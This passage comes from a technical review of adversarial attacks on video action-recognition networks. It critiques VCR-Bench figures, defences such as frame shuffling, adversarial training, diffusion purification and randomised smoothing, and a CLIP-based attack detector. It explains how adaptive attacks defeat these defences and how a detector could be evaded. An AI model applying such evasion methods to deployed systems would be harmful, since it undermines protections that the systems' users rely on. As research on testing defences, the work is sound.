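For targeted attacks, researchers must also choose what counts as a success. If the attacker wants a basketball clip labelled "diving" and the network labels it "surfing", the attack has missed its target, but the network is still wrong. Counting only the attacker's chosen label gives a lower success rate than counting any error.

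### Attack strength and frame sampling

The budget often matters most. BMTC's average fooling rate rose from 5% at a budget of 4/255 to 94% at 32/255. The number and size of the steps also matter. With a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1/255, no pixel value could change by more than 10/255, and the network would look more robust than it is. Researchers can check for this by adding steps until the fooling rate levels off.

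For query-based attacks, the equivalent limit is the number of queries. VCR-Bench limits black-box attacks to 200 iterations, while some of the query-based attacks described earlier needed thousands of queries per video. If such an attack fails after 200 iterations, it might have succeeded with more.

The choice of frames can even remove a perturbation altogether. A system that takes 16 frames at a stride of 4 might use frames 1, 5, 9, ..., 61. If the attacker perturbs only those frames and the system starts one frame later, it uses frames 2, 6, 10, ..., 62, which are all clean. VCR-Bench picks frames by a fixed rule to make its results reproducible, so the attack and the final test use the same frames. Perturbing every frame avoids this problem, but the attack may still weaken when the perturbation and the clip start at different points, as it did with the dual-purpose perturbation.

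### Sampling error

Even with identical settings, a different random choice of test clips would give a different rate. For a fooling rate p measured on n clips, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A rate of 70% measured on 101 clips has a standard error of 0.0456, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 points, from 61% to 79%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many clips.

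Test sets of about 100 clips are common in transfer studies. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VideoPure*, a study of a defence, used one video from each of UCF101's 101 classes and cited the temporal translation study as a precedent. The table assumes that the earlier study used the same number for UCF101. The universal flickering attack is there for comparison:

| Result | Test clips | Fooling rate | 95% interval |
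|---|---|---|---|
| Universal flicker on I3D | 5,000 | 93.0% | ±0.7 points |
| FeatureFool, one network and dataset | 100 | 70% | ±9.0 points |
| BMTC, UCF101 | 101 | 66.3% | ±9.2 points |
| Temporal translation, UCF101 | 101 (assumed) | 48.6% | ±9.7 points |
| Transferred attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash | at most 100 | 48.8% | at least ±9.8 points |

The rates for BMTC and temporal translation are averages over several pairs of networks, which reduces the noise. But all the pairs share the same clips, so 12 pairs aren't 12 independent tests. A comparison between two attacks is more precise than it appears from the table if both use the same clips, because an unusually easy clip raises both success rates.

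The formula also assumes that the clips are independent, so a test set with several videos from one of UCF101's groups contains less information than the same number of independent clips.

### How visible is a perturbation?

Researchers can't show every attacked clip to viewers, so most of them also use formulas that compare it with the original. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

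PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared change in pixel value. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) falls as MSE rises, so a higher PSNR means a smaller change. Averaging over a whole clip can hide a large change in one frame. If an attack changes every pixel value in one frame of a 32-frame clip by 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, that frame has a PSNR of 24.0 decibels. If the other 31 frames stay the same, the whole clip has an MSE of 8 and a PSNR of 39.1 decibels.

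The order of averaging also affects PSNR. Calculating a PSNR for each clip and then averaging gives the most heavily altered clips less weight, because PSNR is logarithmic. In VCR-Bench, attacks on a model called TAdaFormer had an average PSNR of 41.9 decibels, but their average MSE of 15.68 corresponds to a PSNR of 36.2 decibels.

Three other measures try to come closer to human vision:

- SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas of the picture. Identical pictures score 1.
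- LPIPS passes both pictures through an image network and measures the distance between their features. Identical pictures score 0.
- VMAF, developed at Netflix, combines several quality measures into a score of up to 100, using ratings from viewers.

These measures can disagree. The attacks on TimeSformer and ILA, two of the transformers in VCR-Bench, had average SSIM scores of 0.941 and 0.912, which suggest that the attacks on ILA are more visible. But their VMAF scores, 90.9 and 95.4, suggest the opposite. An attack can also score well on a measure because its designers included that measure in its objective.

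Measures that compare one frame at a time, such as PSNR, do not detect flicker. Adding 5 to every value in every frame gives the same PSNR as adding 5 and subtracting 5 in alternate frames, but only the second makes the picture flicker. The roughness measure used for the flickering attack distinguishes these two cases, and Tang and colleagues report a measure of temporal inconsistency alongside SSIM and PSNR for FeatureFool. VCR-Bench has no separate measure of flicker, even though its attacks are on video.

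### The VCR-Bench results

VCR-Bench contains 30 models, 14 attacks and ten defences. Plinskiy and colleagues tested them on 100 randomly chosen Kinetics-400 videos, with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps for white-box attacks. Their main results cover 19 models, averaged over the attacks:

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Fooling rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 80.0% | 49.5% | 40.4% |
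| TSM | 63.1% | 54.9% | 28.5% |
| TSN | 67.8% | 58.4% | 28.2% |
| TPN | 63.1% | 59.6% | 25.5% |
| ONE-PEACE | 71.1% | 60.7% | 28.0% |
| Video Swin | 74.8% | 62.0% | 28.4% |
| TSM with non-local layers | 62.6% | 64.2% | 22.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.1% | 66.0% | 28.6% |
| TimeSformer | 75.2% | 66.1% | 25.5% |
| ILA | 79.6% | 66.2% | 27.0% |
| TANet | 60.6% | 67.0% | 20.0% |
| MViTv2 | 75.7% | 67.6% | 24.5% |
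| UniFormer | 76.5% | 68.4% | 24.2% |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 27.0% |
| VideoMAE | 76.7% | 69.1% | 23.7% |
| C2D | 66.9% | 69.2% | 20.6% |
| ActionCLIP | 66.9% | 72.4% | 18.5% |
| AMD | 77.8% | 72.6% | 21.3% |
| R(2+1)D | 47.0% | 76.9% | 10.8% |

High accuracy on ordinary videos does not protect a model from attacks. UniFormerV2 was the most accurate model before the attacks, but its fooling rate was slightly above average.

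The attacks behind these figures differ widely in strength. I-FGSM fooled undefended models 93.0% of the time, while ST-Adv, which moves pixels instead of changing their values, fooled them 9.6% of the time. An attacker would choose one of the stronger attacks, so a fooling rate of 66% for TimeSformer doesn't mean that a third of its predictions are safe.

Plinskiy and colleagues describe the attacks as targeted, but in every row, robust accuracy equals the original accuracy times the share of attacks that failed. For VideoMAE, 76.70% × (1 − 0.6906) = 23.73%. This would mean that every failed attack left the correct label in place, whereas a targeted attack should sometimes produce a label that is neither correct nor the target. "Success" probably means any wrong label, unless they calculated robust accuracy from the other two figures.

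The differences between models are also less certain than they look in the table. R(2+1)D labelled only about 47 of the 100 videos correctly, so the fooling rate of a single attack on it has an interval of about ±12 points, compared with about ±11 for TAdaFormer. The 27-point gap between these two models is unlikely to be due to chance, but another 100 videos could easily change much of the order of the models between them. The runs behind each row also can't all have used the same 100 videos, because accuracy before the attack would then always be a whole percentage.

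### Does it matter how a model combines frames?

Plinskiy and colleagues conclude from these results that robustness depends less on whether a model is a convolutional network or a transformer than on how it combines information across frames. The first half of this claim holds up well. The seven convolutional networks have an average fooling rate of 64.3%, and the 12 transformers and related models 65.8%, while the rates within each group vary by more than 20 points.

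The second half has much less support. Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that TAdaFormer does well because the way it combines frames adapts over time. But TANet also has a component that adapts to each video over time, and its fooling rate is 67.0%. The two models differ in many other respects, including their basic architecture, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of this adaptation.

TSM with and without non-local layers is a closer comparison. TSM moves some features to neighbouring frames, and non-local layers compare distant parts of the clip. The fooling rate was nine percentage points higher with these layers. This is consistent with the idea that how a model combines frames affects the fooling rate, but with about 63 correctly labelled videos per model, the difference could be chance.

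TAdaFormer's low fooling rate may also be partly due to the attack's 20-step limit. Attacks on TAdaFormer made larger changes than those on VideoMAE and used an average of 18.9 steps, compared with 11.4. Allowing more steps might raise the rate considerably.

Evidence from related problems is mixed. Musso (2026) found that detectors of fake videos were more robust when they combined evidence over many frames, which agrees with the claim. But perturbations transferred best between detectors of the same architecture family, so family may matter for transfer even if it hardly affects white-box attacks. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* found that transformers handled accidental damage to a video better than convolutional networks did, but this kind of robustness evidently doesn't make a model hard to attack.

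To test the claim properly, researchers would have to train several versions of one model on the same data, changing only how it combines frames.

### Simple defences in VCR-Bench

The published defence results cover six simple changes to the video before the model receives it. MI-FGSM and AMI-FGSM are versions of I-FGSM with momentum, and the Korhonen and Zhang attacks come from research on measuring image quality. The figures are robust accuracies, averaged over the models:

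| Defence | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | AMI-FGSM | Korhonen | ST-Adv | Zhang, DISTS | Zhang, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 7.8% | 8.0% | 9.2% | 67.0% | 65.0% | 3.8% |
| Crop and resize | 9.2% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 56.0% | 71.4% | 71.0% | 6.8% |
| Flip | 5.5% | 8.5% | 8.3% | 10.9% | 66.6% | 63.5% | 4.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2% | 9.5% | 9.6% | 34.7% | 61.8% | 61.1% | 4.4% |
| Rotation | 14.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% | 58.0% | 63.5% | 64.2% | 8.0% |
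| Temporal shuffling | 5.3% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 24.9% | 67.2% | 68.7% | 3.6% |
| Median over frames | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 8.7% | 61.8% | 60.5% | 2.9% |

No defence kept accuracy above 8.0% against the attack that worked best against it. Rotation raised accuracy under the Korhonen attack from 9.2% to 58.0%, but an attacker can switch to another method.

Plinskiy and colleagues say they use adaptive attacks when a defence is differentiable or has a usable approximation, and mark other results as non-adaptive. No result in the defence table has this mark. Each defence in the table moves, blends or selects pixel values, so an attacker can compute gradients through it, and by the stated rule every row should be adaptive. The result for flipping supports this. A perturbation computed for the unflipped video would probably lose much of its effect when the video is flipped, but flipping raised accuracy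 against I-FGSM by only 0.3 points.

### Why the results for shuffling disagree

Three differences could explain why shuffling did so well in the original study and so badly in VCR-Bench. The original study used half the budget, its attacks were untargeted, and its main attacks took no account of the defence. Jiang and colleagues also tested shuffling, which makes it possible to separate some of these. The figures are accuracies with shuffling in place:

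| Test | Budget | Attack ignores shuffling | Attack allows for shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues, SlowFast on Kinetics-400 | 4/255 | 89.1% | 94.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues, SlowFast on Kinetics-400 | 4/255 | 80.0% | 3.0% to 4.0% |
| Plinskiy and colleagues, average over models | 8/255 | not given | 5.3% (apparently adaptive) |

At the same budget of 4/255, adaptive attacks reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 4.0% or less. The larger budget in VCR-Bench may add to the effect but isn't needed to explain it. The attacker's goal can't explain it either, because targeted attacks are normally harder than untargeted ones and should have left accuracy higher in VCR-Bench.

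Jiang and colleagues also ran EOT, the adaptive attack from the original study, with 20 random versions of the defence at each step, and accuracy fell to 3.0%. So an attack can cover enough of the possible frame orders to succeed, although Hwang and colleagues had thought there might be too many.

An attacker may not need to know about the shuffling. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the temporal translation attack reduced accuracy to between 4% and 13% without taking the defence into account. Shuffling works against perturbations that depend on each frame's exact position, and those made by temporal translation depend on it less.

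### Adversarial training

The defences above change the video. Adversarial training changes the network, by training it on attacked clips with their correct labels. With θ for the network's weights, it solves

minimise over θ the average of max J(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The inner maximum is an ordinary attack that has to run again for every batch of training clips. This takes a lot of computation for video, so *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the inner attack to a single step. On its own, a single step gives much weaker protection.

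One defence separates each training clip into a blurred version and the remaining fine detail. It shifts the detail by a few frames and adds it back, so that the network learns to depend less on fine detail, where the researchers believe most of the perturbation lies. A stronger alteration also mixes in detail from other videos. The training penalises the network when its predictions for the weakly and strongly altered versions of a clip differ.

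They trained with a budget of 8/255 and tested with larger ones, using AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks. These are the results on UCF101:

| Network and training | No attack | AutoAttack, 10/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18, ordinary | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.8% | not given |
| 3D ResNet-18, multi-step adversarial | 42.5% | 30.4% | 24.5% | 102 minutes |
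| 3D ResNet-18, new method | 44.5% | 35.7% | 31.3% | 40 minutes |
| Video Swin, ordinary | 59.9% | 3.3% | 2.0% | not given |
| Video Swin, multi-step adversarial | 40.2% | 27.1% | 22.1% | 372 minutes |
| Video Swin, new method | 61.7% | 46.2% | 37.3% | 115 minutes |

The reported speed-up of nearly 490% is relative to a slower earlier method. On the ResNet, the new method was about two and a half times as fast as multi-step adversarial training.

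These attacks tested the actual defence, because the протection lies in the network's weights, which any white-box attack on the network uses. The accuracies are all multiples of about 0.11 points, which suggests around 910 test clips and a confidence interval of ±3 points, much narrower than in most transfer studies.

But 44.5% is a poor starting point, since the TSM network in the background tests described earlier labelled 94.6% of ordinary UCF101 videos correctly. It isn't clear that the method would protect a much better network equally well.

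Some of the PGD results also look wrong. On HMDB51, a ResNet with multi-step adversarial training labelled 15.7% of clips correctly without an attack and 26.4% under PGD at 10/255. An attacker could always leave the clip unchanged, so a proper attack shouldn't raise accuracy. The AutoAttack results for that network don't have this problem.

### Diffusion purification

Purification tries to remove the perturbation before the network receives the clip. VideoPure does this with a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noise into realistic video:

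1. Compress the clip with the diffusion model's encoder and add noise over six steps. Each step uses the noise predicted for the first frame in every frame.
2. Remove the noise step by step. The result keeps most of the scene but should lose fine detail such as the perturbation.
3. At each step, push the result away from the original input, and use optical flow to keep neighbouring frames consistent.
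4. Give the cleaned versions from all the steps to the action recognition network and choose the label that wins the most votes.

This takes 8.5 seconds per clip on the graphics card used in the study, against 37.8 seconds for the next-best purification method.

To attack such a defence, an attacker needs gradients through the diffusion model, which can require too much memory. BPDA, short for "backward pass differentiable approximation", avoids this. The attacker runs the whole defence forwards but, when computing the gradient, treats the defence as if it had left the clip unchanged. Another method, Diffattack, computes more accurate gradients by working through the diffusion steps in segments. With a budget of 4/255, VideoPure gave these accuracies:

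| Attack | NL, UCF101 | SlowFast, UCF101 | NL, Kinetics | SlowFast, Kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 98% | 91% | 93% |
| PGD, ignoring the defence | 94.1% | 75.2% | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| PGD with BPDA | 100% | 90.1% | 98.0% | 91.0% |
| PGD with Diffattack | 89.1% | 63.4% | 81.0% | 71.0% |
| Temporal translation, ignoring the defence | 55.4% | 68.3% | 61.0% | 66.0% |

The BPDA row can't be a reliable measure of security. In all four tests, accuracy was higher when the attacker allowed for the defence than when the attacker ignored it, and in two tests it was higher than with no attack at all. On the NL network with UCF101, accuracy under PGD with BPDA stayed at 100% for budgets of 4, 8 and 16/255, while under ordinary PGD it fell from 94.1% to 73.3%. An effective attack should reduce accuracy further when given a larger budget, so the approximate gradients were probably pointing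 in a useless direction. Jiang and colleagues designed parts of VideoPure to make gradients hard to estimate, which can defeat an attack without removing the weakness in the network.

VideoPure's reported accuracy averages 82.3% over six attacks, but an attacker can choose the most effective one. Under the most effective attack in each of the four tests, its accuracy is 55.4%, 63.4%, 61.0% and 66.0%, an average of about 61%. The same calculation gives about 48% for the next-best method, so VideoPure still ranks first.

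VideoPure's accuracy was 73.3% under AutoAttack, but Jiang and colleagues tested only 30 videos because one part of the attack took 10.3 hours for a single video. With so few videos, the 95% confidence interval is about ±16 points. Against perturbations transferred from another network at 16/255, VideoPure raised average accuracy from 32.3% to 50.8%, so about half of those clips still fooled the network. VCR-Bench includes VideoPure but omits it from its published defence table.

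### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of a clip with different random noise and takes the most common label. It offers a guarantee that the other defences here lack. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network labels a noisy copy correctly with probability p, no perturbation shorter than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the final label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

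For video, this guarantee covers only very small perturbations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, it covers perturbations with a length of up to 0.58. A perturbation that changes every value in a 32-frame clip by 4/255 has a length of about 34, nearly 60 times that limit. Smoothing may still help against such a perturbation in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Hwang and colleagues included smoothing in their comparison, together with a version that removes the added noise before classification. These are the accuracies on their 1,900 clips:

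| Network and defence | No attack | I-FGSM | Flickering | EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, smoothing | 77.9% | 44.4% | 34.8% | 55.1% |
| I3D, denoised smoothing | 88.3% | 60.1% | 36.8% | 31.1% |
| SlowFast, smoothing | 77.8% | 45.7% | 40.9% | 58.6% |
| SlowFast, denoised smoothing | 92.2% | 51.5% | 46.4% | 36.4% |

Smoothing lowers accuracy on ordinary clips by more than 20 points. It also gives little protection against the flickering attack, which reduced an undefended I3D's accuracy to 29.3%. The random noise it adds varies from pixel to pixel, so it may do little to hide a colour change that covers the whole frame.

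With denoised smoothing, I3D's accuracy under EOT was about half its accuracy under I-FGSM. With plain smoothing, EOT reduced accuracy less than I-FGSM did on both networks, which suggests that the adaptive attack was weak, as in the shuffling results. I3D's true accuracy under a well-designed attack is probably below 44%.

### Detecting attacked clips

A system can also try to recognise attacked clips and reject them. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, compare the action recognition network with the image-text model CLIP. CLIP scores 32 frames against every class name, and the detector averages the scores and turns them into probabilities, p_c. With pₐ for the network's own prediction, the detection score is

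α = ½ × (D(pₐ‖p_c) + D(p_c‖pₐ))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as two sets of probabilities become less alike. If the network predicts "tennis" and CLIP favours "basketball", α is high. The detector rejects any clip whose α exceeds a threshold set on clean clips.

Mumcu and Yilmaz measure detection performance with the AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a random attacked clip a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The better version of their detector, which uses only the network's top label and ignores its confidence, averaged 0.911 over four attacks and four networks, with a lowest value of 0.837. A detector based on frame shuffling averaged 0.645, and AdvIT, an older detector based on optical flow, averaged 0.552.

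The tests used equal numbers of clean and attacked clips, with more than 1,500 of each for every network. In practice, attacked clips would be rare. Suppose 100 clips in 100,000 carry a perturbation, and the detector catches 80 of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of clean clips. It would raise about 5,000 false alarms, and over 98% of its alarms would be false. The tests also used only clean clips that the network had labelled correctly. Ordinary mistakes by the network or by CLIP would cause further false alarms. CLIP relies heavily on backgrounds, so a clip of someone playing tennis in an unusual place might trigger one.

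None of the four attacks was designed to avoid detection. They used full access to the action recognition network but did not take CLIP into account. Because CLIP is public, an attacker could compute gradients through both models and look for a perturbation that makes them predict the same wrong label. The AUC of 0.911 therefore applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it.

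### Results by class and the labels errors go to

None of these tests is designed to show whether a perturbation made for one action works on another. With one clip per class, the result for tennis is a single success or failure. Even comparing all 50 sports in UCF101 with the other 51 classes wouldn't help much, because at fooling rates around 70%, the difference would have a confidence interval of about ±18 percentage points. VCR-Bench has only 100 videos, so at least 300 of the Kinetics-400 classes have none.

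The Kinetics-400 validation set is larger, with about 20,000 clips, or 50 per class. That is enough to measure a 70% fooling rate for one sport to within about 13 percentage points. To measure transfer across actions directly, researchers would compute a perturbation on one sport and test it separately on each of the others. Testing 50 sports this way would require 2,450 combinations, so they might start with a few groups that share a scene, such as pool sports and grass sports.

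Researchers would also need to report which wrong labels the network assigns, to show whether errors stay within a group of similar sports. VCR-Bench already provides most of the software for such a test. It records each video's label before and after the attack, supports UCF101, and includes a universal perturbation among its 14 attacks.
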